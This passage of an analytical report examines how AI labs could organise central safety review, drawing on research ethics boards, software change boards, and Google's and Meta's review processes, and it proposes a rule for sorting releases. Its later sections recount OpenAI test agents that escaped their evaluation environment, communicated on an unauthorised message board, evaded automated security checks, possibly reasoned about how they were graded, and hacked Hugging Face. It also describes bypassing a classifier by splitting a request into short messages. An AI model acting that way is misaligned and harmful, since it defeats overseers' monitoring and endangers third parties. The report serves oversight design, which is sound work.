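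Knowledge about researchers is harder to put on a form. One board chair kept a mental list of "turkeys", including well-meaning but clueless investigators and people who always tried to take shortcuts, and said that none of this reached a central board. Another described calls in which a hospital warned the board about a particular investigator whose paperwork looked fine. But some interviewees thought a central board could be more objective because it would not worry about hurting researchers' feelings or have colleagues trying to use their influence.

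Central boards can ask for local knowledge, but a standard form may collect little of it. Klitzman and colleagues examined a form with three questions, about state laws, community or cultural differences, and whether adulthood began at 18. None of them covered whether the investigator was overworked or had broken the rules before. A central board may also lack experience that a local board has. An official at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia complained that some of the central boards proposed to his hospital had little or no discernible experience of research on children.

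Centralising also means that fewer boards have a chance to notice dangers that aren't specific to a site. An official quoted in *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* (Corneli and McKenna, 2023) recalled that one board out of 14 would sometimes spot a missing risk, and the warning would then spread to the others. If each board has a 10% chance of noticing a hidden risk, the chance that at least one of 14 independent boards notices it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%, compared with 10% for a single board.

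That figure is too optimistic, because the boards all read the same protocol and will miss some of the same risks. Extra boards, like extra reviewers in a lab, also raise more false alarms. If the board that finds the risk has no way to tell the other 13, it protects only its own hospital. A lab with many reviewing teams would have the same problem, and could partly solve it by sending every serious objection to all the teams with a similar system.

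### Time, money and workload

Nelson and his colleagues at UNC ran a rare randomised comparison of central and local review. It covered 43 consecutive industry-sponsored trials from 32 sponsors over six months. UNC's own board reviewed all of them. Random assignment then determined which investigators could register with the central board for their trial, and neither the investigators nor UNC's reviewers knew which group a trial was in. The team estimated that relying on central boards could save around 20 days per trial.

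The saving depended on already having agreements with those boards. Twenty central boards met UNC's conditions, the university reached agreements with 13, and the trials used eight. Relias Media also reported that 85% of the researchers thought central review would eventually be quicker, which is encouraging but only an opinion.

The team recorded the problems that UNC's board raised on studies a central board had already reviewed or approved. These records could have shown whether the second review often caught serious dangers that central review had missed, or added little because it mostly asked for new wording. That question is more important than speed, but Relias Media's account gives the time savings and not the results of this comparison.

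A central board can speed up approval without saving money overall. In 2010, Wagner and colleagues estimated that hospitals using the National Cancer Institute's board got approval about a month sooner and with less staff time. But with so few hospitals using the board at the time, it cost more to run than it saved. A central panel for AI releases would also have fixed costs, so a lab with only a few releases a year may pay a lot for each review.

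European evidence, by contrast, suggests that central review is slower. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked approvals for a study of traumatic brain injury. Centres that needed only local approval waited a median of 50 days, while those that needed central approval waited 138. The local group had only 10 centres, and the countries also differed in other ways, so centralisation may not have caused the whole delay.

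Among the central systems, the median was 98 days where one approval covered the whole country and no local review followed. It was 189 days where centres had to get central approval and then go through another extensive local review. This second arrangement took the longest, and many labs would be tempted to copy it by adding a panel and keeping every existing sign-off.

American institutions have found it hard to give up their own checks. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* describes ADAPTABLE, a large aspirin trial whose leaders expected one board to review the protocol for every site. Many sites could not fully hand over their oversight, and most ended up sharing it in some way. In one arrangement, a single board approved the study and each site then added an administrative approval.

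Some institutions checked the central board's work against their own policies, a practice that officials interviewed by Corneli and McKenna called shadow review. In one case, a study coordinator found that a hospital was about to send a study to its full board even though another board had already taken responsibility for it. The coordinator blamed a lack of understanding and trust. If an AI lab's teams don't trust the central panel, they too may quietly repeat its work, or assume it has covered something it never examined.

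Central review also moved work from many institutions to the one reviewing the study. Institutions that relied on another board said their workload had fallen, and one could now give more attention to its high-risk studies. The reviewing boards' workload grew, and one board had taken three full-time employees from other duties. One official described a minimal-risk study with 50 sites, each of which wanted its own approval letter and consent form, so a single amendment could mean changing 50 documents.

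One board held a separate day of consultation before deciding on a study with difficult ethical questions, because it wanted to hear from the other institutions, whose input centralisation had removed. A lab's panel could do the same for an unusual release, and would probably learn more than from a form.

Some delays lie outside ethics review. Even with a single IRB, each hospital still has to carry out radiation safety checks. In the improvement study with 14 sites, boards took about 14 days, but the sites took 45 days to submit their applications and another 30 to start after approval. Board review accounted for about 16% of the wait. HHS attributes some of the delay in American trials to contract and budget negotiations. A lab should likewise find out which steps delay a release before blaming the reviewers.

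Central boards seem able to work well for a stable group of similar studies. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a board at the University of Cincinnati that serves StrokeNet, a national network for stroke trials. The board has approved 17 studies since 2014, though that number isn't evidence that the approvals were right. The university refined its procedures over that time, and with so few studies in a single field, the board has had time to learn.

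### A death at Johns Hopkins and a fake device

Two well-known failures show what can go wrong with a review board, whether local or central. In May 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, inhaled the drug hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins University study of how lungs keep their airways open. Her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June.

Published reports, some from the 1950s, had linked the drug to lung damage. The researchers had not found them, and the board had approved the study without asking for enough evidence that the drug was safe to inhale. An earlier volunteer had developed a cough, which the researchers did not report to the board before giving Roche the drug.

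Federal investigators found that the university's boards did not individually discuss most new proposals at their meetings. The boards had too many studies to review. The government briefly suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people.

The Hopkins board belonged to the hospital and was local in that sense, but it was the central panel for the university's many research teams. It failed in the way central panels are most likely to fail. Each new team added to its work without giving its members more time to do it. The board also depended on the researchers to find the old reports and to tell it about the cough. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to search the literature independently.

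The other failure involved Coast IRB, a company that charged for its reviews. In 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation, and asked three independent boards to approve a study of it. Coast approved it. After GAO revealed the test, Coast stopped accepting new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

The investigators also registered an imaginary review board with the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which did not review boards' competence before registering them. According to GAO, officials said that registration was never meant to be a meaningful check, and the office later added a disclaimer to its website.

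The other two boards did not approve the device, so the test does not show that commercial boards approve whatever they are sent. GAO did not send the study to university boards, and some of them might have approved it too. But a sponsor that applied to all three boards would have received one approval.

The Hopkins board failed to look for information that existed, while the Coast board failed to check information that was false. Merging a country's boards into one would not have fixed either fault, nor would splitting them up. The Hopkins board needed fewer studies to review and its own means of checking for known dangers. Coast needed to verify what applicants told it and to have less reason to please them.

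### Who chooses and pays the board

Since the Coast test, commercial and other independent boards have reviewed a growing share of research on certain investigational drugs, rising from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO. Over the same period, the number of independent boards fell, largely because they merged, and private equity investment contributed to the consolidation. The companies WCG and Advarra each grew out of a series of these mergers.

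The single IRB rules may send more work to commercial boards, because researchers expect institutions to prefer boards experienced in reviewing for many sites. Some policymakers worry that pressure from owners will lead these boards to prioritize reviewing more studies over reviewing them carefully. A board that refuses a sponsor's study may also lose that sponsor's next one.

University boards also have conflicts of interest. They review their colleagues' work, and their employers want the grants and prestige that research brings. Moving a study from a university board to a company therefore doesn't clearly make the review less independent, because the company is further from the researchers, though closer to the sponsor. An official told Corneli and McKenna that institutions used to pick which outside boards to trust, but now had to accept the chosen board or lose the funding.

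The argument became more pressing in 2025 and 2026, as the government renewed its push for a single board in private trials. According to DIA Global Forum, FDA's proposal would have the sponsor select the board. HHS argued in its June 2026 roadmap that reviewing the same document repeatedly creates a burden without a corresponding benefit to participants. The roadmap's passage on board reform does not address who should choose or pay the remaining board. Ropes & Gray listed the choice of board among the questions institutions would have to work out.

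Mergers between review boards give sponsors fewer chances to shop around for a lenient one. But if one company reviews a large share of all drug trials, a gap in its standard questions affects every trial it reviews.

Inspection might catch such a gap, but for years few inspections covered independent boards. FDA found in 2024 that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine visits a year, three times as many as FDA was making. At that existing pace, each board would be inspected roughly once every 15 years. FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years and has no fixed timetable for the rest. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

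These inspections check whether boards follow the rules, such as keeping proper minutes and having enough members present. A board can follow all of these rules and still approve a dangerous study.

Outsiders also struggle to study the largest companies. Klitzman and colleagues invited 30 independent boards to be interviewed and recruited seven. None of the four largest for-profit boards took part, though three had agreed at first and then withdrew after changes in their ownership and leadership. As a result, much of what researchers know about central review comes from the boards most willing to take part.

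### Hardly anyone has measured the harm prevented

This research provides considerable evidence on how long reviews take and how much boards disagree, but almost none on how many injuries or deaths either arrangement prevents. Klitzman and colleagues found in 2019 that earlier studies of central boards had looked only at efficiency, and that no published research had directly examined the quality of the boards' reviews.

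Molly Klote ran the Office for Human Research Protections for six months before the government dismissed her in July 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she, too, thought nobody had gathered the data to show whether the single IRB requirement and other recent changes to the Common Rule were working.

Klote thought a single IRB was a good idea in theory, but in her previous job at the Department of Veterans Affairs she had found the requirement extremely difficult to follow. Some universities' computer systems did not meet federal security rules, so the department could not send them the data they needed to act as the reviewing board, and it had to grant many exemptions.

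Klote had planned to find out what worked by experiment. Federal agencies can waive parts of the Common Rule for an experiment, which would let them randomly assign some studies to a new procedure and compare the results. Veterans Affairs had agreed verbally to pay for someone to coordinate such trials for five years. The agreement was still unsigned when Klote left, and she doubted that her old office had enough staff to take it up.

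The harm that boards prevent is hard to count because deaths like Roche's are rare and nobody learns what would have happened in a study that a board refused or redesigned. GAO noted that boards are only one of several protections for participants, and that there were no validated measures of how well boards work. It suggested ways to assess them, including peer audits of their decisions and mock protocols. The health department held meetings to discuss the options, and GAO closed its recommendation although the department had adopted no new measure.

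The evidence shows that central review reduces duplication and, in some settings, delay. It doesn't establish that participants are equally safe under central review, or that the extra boards in local review prevent harm. HHS's claim that repeated reviews bring no matching benefit goes further than this evidence. The undercover test is the most direct evidence of whether boards stop a bad study, but it covered only three boards.

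### What carries over to an AI lab

The best-supported lesson is to agree on who will check what before handing a review to another board. Hospitals that did not do this got unofficial second reviews, missing local information and long delays. A lab that creates a panel should write down which checks the panel takes over, which stay with the teams, and which old sign-offs will end. It should also expect the panel's workload to grow with every team that relies on it, and limit how many cases each member handles.

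The lesson about local knowledge also applies to AI labs, although the knowledge is different. A hospital's board knows its patients and colleagues, while a product team knows how customers use a system and which parts tend to break. A panel can ask for this knowledge, but the team may prefer not to put the most useful facts in writing, such as that its best tester left halfway through the evaluation. The panel would probably learn more of these facts by talking to the testers directly than by sending a questionnaire.

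The evidence on who pays for review also applies to AI labs. A lab that hires an outside reviewer should not let the team seeking approval choose the firm. If the board of directors handled payment, the reviewer would have less reason to please the product team, though the lab would still be the customer.

Other features of research ethics boards are harder to transfer to AI labs. The boards' power comes from law. Under the Common Rule, a hospital's managers may block a study that its board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has refused. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can go ahead against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Copying a board's membership and paperwork would not give a lab's panel that veto, and boards might behave quite differently if managers could overrule them.

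An IRB must also include at least one person with no other connection to the institution. A single outsider may not change many votes, but the other members have to explain themselves to someone whose career doesn't depend on theirs. The panels that review releases at AI labs consist mostly of employees, so many of these panels lack a form of independence that even a weak local board has.

When each hospital has its own review board, a bad decision by one board affects only that hospital. AI labs often lack this protection. Suppose a dangerous trial goes to 40 local boards that decide independently, each with a 20% chance of missing the danger. On average, the trial starts at eight hospitals. If one central board with the same 20% chance reviews it instead, the trial starts either at all 40 hospitals or at none. The average is still eight, but the trial is much more likely to start at every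 hospital. A general release of an AI model resembles the central case whichever team approves it, because it reaches every user at once. A lab that distributes review among teams would still need to release the model in stages to get the protection that separate hospitals provide.

Finally, an IRB protects people whom the researchers can identify. They sign a consent form, they can leave the study, and doctors can examine them if they fall ill. If the imaginary model Heron helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients will not have agreed to the risk and may never learn that a model was involved. A lab's reviewers have to consider people who will not appear in any record, so they will find it even harder than an IRB does to learn whom they failed to protect.

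## Deciding which releases go to the central panel

A central panel can examine a release properly only if its members have the time. The ethics boards at Johns Hopkins had too many studies to discuss most new proposals individually, and a lab that sends its panel every change to every model will probably have the same problem. Teams therefore have to review some changes themselves, and the lab needs a rule for choosing which.

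### Why a busy panel becomes a slow one

Suppose a panel reviews one case at a time and takes an average of S days per case, while λ new cases arrive per day at random times. The panel is then busy for a fraction ρ = λS of the time.

A new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it. If the panel has L cases on hand on average and each takes S days, the average wait is W = L × S. (This assumes that review times vary a lot, so that a review already under way will take another S days on average.) The number of cases on hand also equals the rate at which they arrive times how long each one stays, so L = λ(W + S). Putting the two together gives:

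W = λS(W + S) = ρ(W + S), so W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If a review takes one day on average, a case waits an average of 4 days when the panel is 80% busy and 19 days when it is 95% busy. Only about 19% more cases would raise the panel's load from 80% to 95%. If every review took exactly a day, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion. A lab's waits may be longer than these estimates because launches tend to bunch together before a conference or after a rival's release.

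A lab facing a 19-day wait could set up a second panel to share the queue, which would cut the average wait to less than a third of a day. But each panel would be idle more than half the time, which is hard to justify in a budget, and the two might reach different verdicts on similar releases.

The panel could bring the wait down to 4 days without hiring anyone by leaving about 16% of the original cases with the teams, and it could still spend a full day on each of the rest. Shortening every review by 13%, or about an hour, would achieve the same wait, and this is tempting because nobody finds out what the extra hour would have turned up. But if the number of cases then doubled, the panel would have to cut reviews to less than half their original length to keep the wait at 4 days.

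### Shorter testing at OpenAI

Pressure to launch can also shorten the testing that a panel relies on. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer model o3 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). METR, an outside evaluator, also wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3 (TechTwisted, *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*).

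OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. These claims could be true of tests that a computer can run overnight, so the drop in testing time from months to days does not by itself show that OpenAI was missing more dangers.

But the Financial Times also reported gaps in OpenAI's testing. OpenAI had promised to test retrained versions of its models to see, for example, how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Automation may explain why tests take less time, but it doesn't explain this omission. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly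 identical to the final models.

OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed o3's test results and found the model below the High level in all three fields that OpenAI's framework covers. The group may well have been right, and none of these accounts identifies harm from o3 that longer testing would have prevented. But the group could judge only the results that testers had time to produce. The accounts are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since paused training and slowed a release over safety.

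### What software companies found out about approval boards

Software companies have faced the same problem for much longer. Many use a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that must approve changes before they go live. DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, has compared companies that work this way with companies that don't.

The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. According to a passage that the software company Redgate reproduces, the researchers looked for evidence that more formal approval was linked to a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure once they are live, and found none. Extra approvals were associated with slower delivery and with larger, less frequent releases, which are likely to carry more risk.

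Similarly, DORA had earlier found that approval by an outside body was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate. The book that reported this, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process.

A survey in *The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, supports part of this. Effective change management correlated strongly with systems staying available, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the failure rate. The problem may therefore be reviewing every change, rather than review itself.

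These are correlations, and causation may run the other way. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* observes that organisations often add approvals after their systems become unstable. If the companies with the worst problems are the most likely to set up boards, a board that prevents failures could look ineffective in a survey.

The change fail rate is also a poor measure of rare disasters. The best-performing teams in the 2019 survey had rates below 15%, and the weakest had rates of 46% to 60%, according to *State Of Dev Ops Report*. If a company made 10,000 changes and 1,500 failed, ten of them catastrophically, a board that stopped only those ten would lower the rate from 15% to 14.9%. No survey would detect that difference, even though preventing catastrophes is what an AI lab wants from a safety panel.

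Recovery differs too. The best software teams could repair a failure within minutes. A lab can withdraw a chatbot almost as fast, but it cannot take back instructions the chatbot has already given an attacker.

The reasons behind DORA's findings apply to AI labs more readily than its numbers do. A slow panel gives teams a reason to combine several changes into one submission. A fault that comes from a combination is harder to trace, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. Reviewers far from the work may also misunderstand what a change does. DORA recommends that colleagues review ordinary changes, with automated tests to catch mistakes, and that companies pick out high-risk changes early for closer scrutiny. It would keep the board for coordination and for major decisions that trade speed against risk.

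Boards may also reject very few changes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that change boards at financial firms approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. A board can also do its job by changing the releases it approves, so High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) goes too far when it concludes that a board that approves everything is no control.

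AI tools are now adding to the number of changes. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. The analyst firm RedMonk points out that AI use was linked to delivering less software in the 2024 survey but more in the 2025 survey. In both years, it was linked to less stable systems. Google Cloud attributes this instability to companies making more changes without strong automated tests and fast feedback. A lab whose developers use AI heavily should therefore expect its panel's queue to grow and more of the changes in it to be faulty.

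### Google's launch engineers

Google handled a similarly large number of launches with a very small central team. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping services running, describes these launch coordination engineers, whom the company first hired as a full-time team in 2004. They advised product teams, checked new services against common standards and approved launches they considered safe. Their job was to put reliability ahead of other goals, so they had less reason to hurry than the product teams did.

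The team averaged five engineers. In three and a half years, one of them took 350 launches through the process, or about two a week, and the whole team handled more than 1,500. They managed this with a shared checklist that paired each question with an action. For example, if users could abuse a service, its developers had to limit how many requests each user could make, and the checklist specified which existing tool to use.

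The engineers kept the checklist short by requiring a good reason for every question, ideally a past launch disaster. At one stage, adding a question needed a vice president's approval. Even so, a new launch engineer needed about six months of training to understand the reasons for the questions. For unfamiliar products such as Android phones, the engineers worked out new questions with specialists instead of using old ones that didn't fit.

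As launches multiplied, the team defined a low-risk class. For example, a launch that needed no new server program and would raise traffic by less than 10% got an almost trivial checklist. By 2008, this class made up 30% of reviews. The checklist later became a self-service tool that other teams reused (Kirsch, 2017, *Reliable Launches at Scale*).

This is good evidence that a few experts can support many teams, but Google does not report how many bad launches those experts stopped. Under this system, launching even a small new service was famously difficult inside Google by 2009, and the company warns that engineers tend to bypass a process they find too burdensome.

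An AI lab would have to change one of Google's rules so that it could accept a question based on a plausible route to severe harm, even if no harm has yet occurred that way. Google wrote its questions after overloaded servers had already caused plenty of trouble, whereas some of the disasters a lab wants to prevent have never happened.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has gone much further in taking routine cases away from central reviewers. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users.

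Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them, which the team then confirms it has met. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. According to Allyn and Bond, the product teams decide whether to ask for a human review.

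Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people checked it.

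Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those decisions, and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. However, internal documents showed that the company was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true, since even a sensitive area has minor cases. It then matters a great deal who decides which cases are minor, and a team with a launch date to meet is a poor choice for that role.

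In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, as The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reported. AI would decide on low-risk updates, and people would check those decisions only later. An audit after launch can improve later decisions, but it can't prevent harm an update has already caused.

By March 2026 Meta was conducting tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Protti (2026), the executive in charge, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI did a first pass in most cases and that experts checked its accuracy. He said the system found risks earlier, including while engineers were still writing code. Earlier detection is an advantage over review by a panel that first hears of a product the week before launch.

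Protti gave no figures for how many dangers the system misses or how often the audits overturn its decisions. If Meta automated 27,000 reviews a year and wrongly treated even one in 1,000 as low-risk, 27 risky changes would reach users without a proper human review.

Meta has released such figures for content moderation, where AI decides which posts to remove. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, while employees called the change "a mess". Moderation is a different task from product review, so neither claim settles how well the product reviews work.

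### How accurate the sorting has to be

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 releases are dangerous. Suppose the panel catches 80% of dangerous releases when it has enough time, but only 60% when it has to rush through all 1,000. If every release goes to the panel, it misses 8 of the 20 dangerous ones.

Now suppose the teams keep 800 releases and the panel reviews the other 200 properly. If d of the 20 dangerous releases reach the panel and the teams catch half of the dangers they keep, the lab misses:

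0.2d + 0.5(20 − d) = 10 − 0.3d

Sorting misses fewer dangerous releases than sending everything to the panel if at least 7 of the 20 dangerous releases reach it. If 18 do, the lab misses 4.6, compared with 8 when it sends everything. But if the teams approve every release they keep, the lab misses 20 − 0.8d, where d is the number of dangerous releases that reach the panel, and sorting is better only when d is at least 16. These rates are invented, but they show that a lab can tolerate fairly crude sorting if its teams review their own cases well, and needs very accurate sorting if they don't.

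### A sorting rule

The following rule combines Google's short checklist with safeguards against the weaknesses in Meta's plan. Nobody has tested it as a whole. A release goes to the panel if any one of five triggers applies:

| Trigger | Send the release to the panel if |
|---|---|
| **Capability** | The model is new, or it beats the last version the panel reviewed on any test of a dangerous ability by more than a margin the panel has set |
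| **Access** | More kinds of people can use the model, customers can retrain it, or outsiders can download its weights |
| **Tools** | The model can take a new kind of action, such as running code, spending money or changing accounts, or can act with less human approval |
| **Users** | The lab expects a new group of users, such as children or people in distress, or users of a language that the safety tests left out |
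| **Changed safeguards** | The change affects what any safeguard blocks, sees or records, or alters the tests or training that a safeguard depends on |

Access to tools should be a separate trigger for central review, because it can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. For example, The Next Web reported in *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* that hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for them.

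For every trigger, the team should compare the release with the last version the panel reviewed, not the previous release. Otherwise ten updates could each raise a dangerous score by slightly less than the margin, and the panel would never see the total increase. This rule also makes it harder for a team to avoid review by splitting one large change into several small ones.

The team answers the five questions first, because it knows the change best. A sorter from the panel's staff, who does not report to the product side, then confirms or changes the answers within one working day. Software should check what it can without relying on the team, such as whether the model has new permissions or whether anyone has edited a safeguard's settings. As with changes to Grok's instructions, the release system should block every release until the sorter has recorded a decision.

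An answer of "don't know" counts as yes. A release also goes to the panel if the team and the sorter disagree, or if an employee asks the panel to examine it. The panel can return a routine case within a day, so a cautious answer causes little delay. The one exception is an urgent repair that only tightens a safeguard. The team can publish it immediately, and the sorter checks the next day that it did nothing else.

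The lab should keep the panel no more than about 80% busy. If the workload exceeds that, the decision owner can add reviewers, or narrow a trigger and record the change and the reasons in writing. The panel should not quietly spend less time on each case.

Finally, the panel's staff should recheck a random sample of the cases that teams kept. Someone who has not seen the original answers goes through the five questions again, and the panel reviews the release if the new answers differ. But a small sample can easily miss the cases that teams should have sent to the panel. If teams keep 800 cases a year and ten of them are such mistakes, a 5% sample of 40 cases has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of the ten. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the staff would have to recheck about 26% of the cases, or more than 200.

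A lab that can't do this can pool several years of results and add extra checks on cases that narrowly missed a trigger. It should keep these extra checks separate from the random ones when it estimates how many cases the teams misroute.

### Three releases of Heron

Suppose the teams working on the imaginary model Heron want to release three changes in the same week.

One is a faster, compressed copy of Heron. It goes to the same customers with the same tools and safeguards. The team's tests show that it is no better than the original at anything dangerous and refuses harmful requests just as often. No trigger applies and the sorter agrees, so the team itself approves the release.

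Another release lets Heron fill in forms on websites, where previously it could only read pages. It can now order goods and open accounts, although the model itself has not changed. The tools trigger applies, probably without dispute, so the panel reviews the release.

The last is a one-line change to make Heron answer faster. A classifier like those on Claude Fable 5 reads every message and blocks dangerous requests. The team wants it to skip messages of fewer than 20 words, most of which are greetings or thanks. The team describes the change as a speed improvement and answers no to all five questions. It believes the safeguard is the same because nobody has altered the classifier.

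By size, this is the most routine of the three. It would fit Google's example of a low-risk launch, since it adds no server program or traffic. But some messages will no longer go through the classifier, so the last trigger applies. The software detects that the edit touches the classifier's settings and alerts the sorter, who isn't sure whether the edit matters and so sends it to the panel.

A security specialist on the panel then tries splitting a dangerous request into a series of short messages. The classifier skips all of them, and Heron combines them and answers the request. The panel asks the team to run the classifier on each short message together with the rest of the conversation, which fixes the problem and keeps some of the speed. Without the software check and the sorter, the change would have gone live based only on the team's word, and random sampling afterwards would have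 had a 5% chance of catching it.

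## Reviewing risky research and internal use before release

Heron's three changes were all releases, but a lab can do serious harm before it asks to release anything. In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where staff were testing the models' hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a panel that reviewed only releases would never have reviewed that prototype. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

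A model can be more dangerous during testing than after release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that their tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the setup a release review would have examined.

Internal use also brings its own dangers. Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. One of their main fears is that a model helping with AI research could secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend and influence the models that come after it. A review of those later models at release would come too late.

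The law offers limited help. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the research prototype was never on the market. OpenAI says its own legal framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", where the danger is that they get around human oversight.

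### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) using an unauthorised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security monitor flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

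Another alert came on 5 July, after an outage. This time, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and later rebuilt it. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or what communication between the agents might mean. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

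Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not stop the evaluation and discover that its own agents were probably responsible until after another internal alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the prototype's model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. A lab needs an up-to-date list of what is running to be sure that everything has stopped.

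OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This is a stronger admission because it accepts that people ought to have acted on what they knew.

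The decision on 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight. The evaluation was supposed to make models hack things, so the responders may have thought that tracing the alert to the test explained it. They may also have seen similar behaviour before. *What happened*, a newsletter article, quotes an anonymous insider who said that related incidents "have been happening for a while". If so, staff may have come to see them as normal, as NASA's engineers did with damage to the shuttle's O-rings, though one anonymous remark is weak evidence for that.

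The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse as a mistake that was clear only in hindsight. By then, responders knew about an administrator-level compromise, and another team had known about the internet access since May. Nobody seems to have connected these two facts for the people in charge of the response.

Better detection alone would not have solved this problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but people at the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The main advantage of an alert over those sightings is that somebody now has to respond to it. Monitors can also miss things that people notice. The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour independently, found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

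### The pause, Astra and the restart

After the breach, OpenAI immediately paused frontier models across its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each workload before letting it resume. Its two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered some of the training of Astra, the model it was preparing to release.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*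 (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

On 27 June, the staff on call let an evaluation continue despite evidence of a problem. In August, however, OpenAI stopped work before it had proof that Astra was Critical, because it could not rule out a problem.

OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement-learning run for more than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to receive that rating, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

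OpenAI gave some evidence for its decision. In tests that tried to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the Hugging Face incident, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

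That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the second test around a failure it already knew about. Its investigation had found agents reasoning about how the evaluation would grade them, so a model might behave well partly because it recognises a test. The result is good evidence that Astra was less likely to repeat the July incident in similar conditions, but weaker evidence about dangers nobody had thought to test for.

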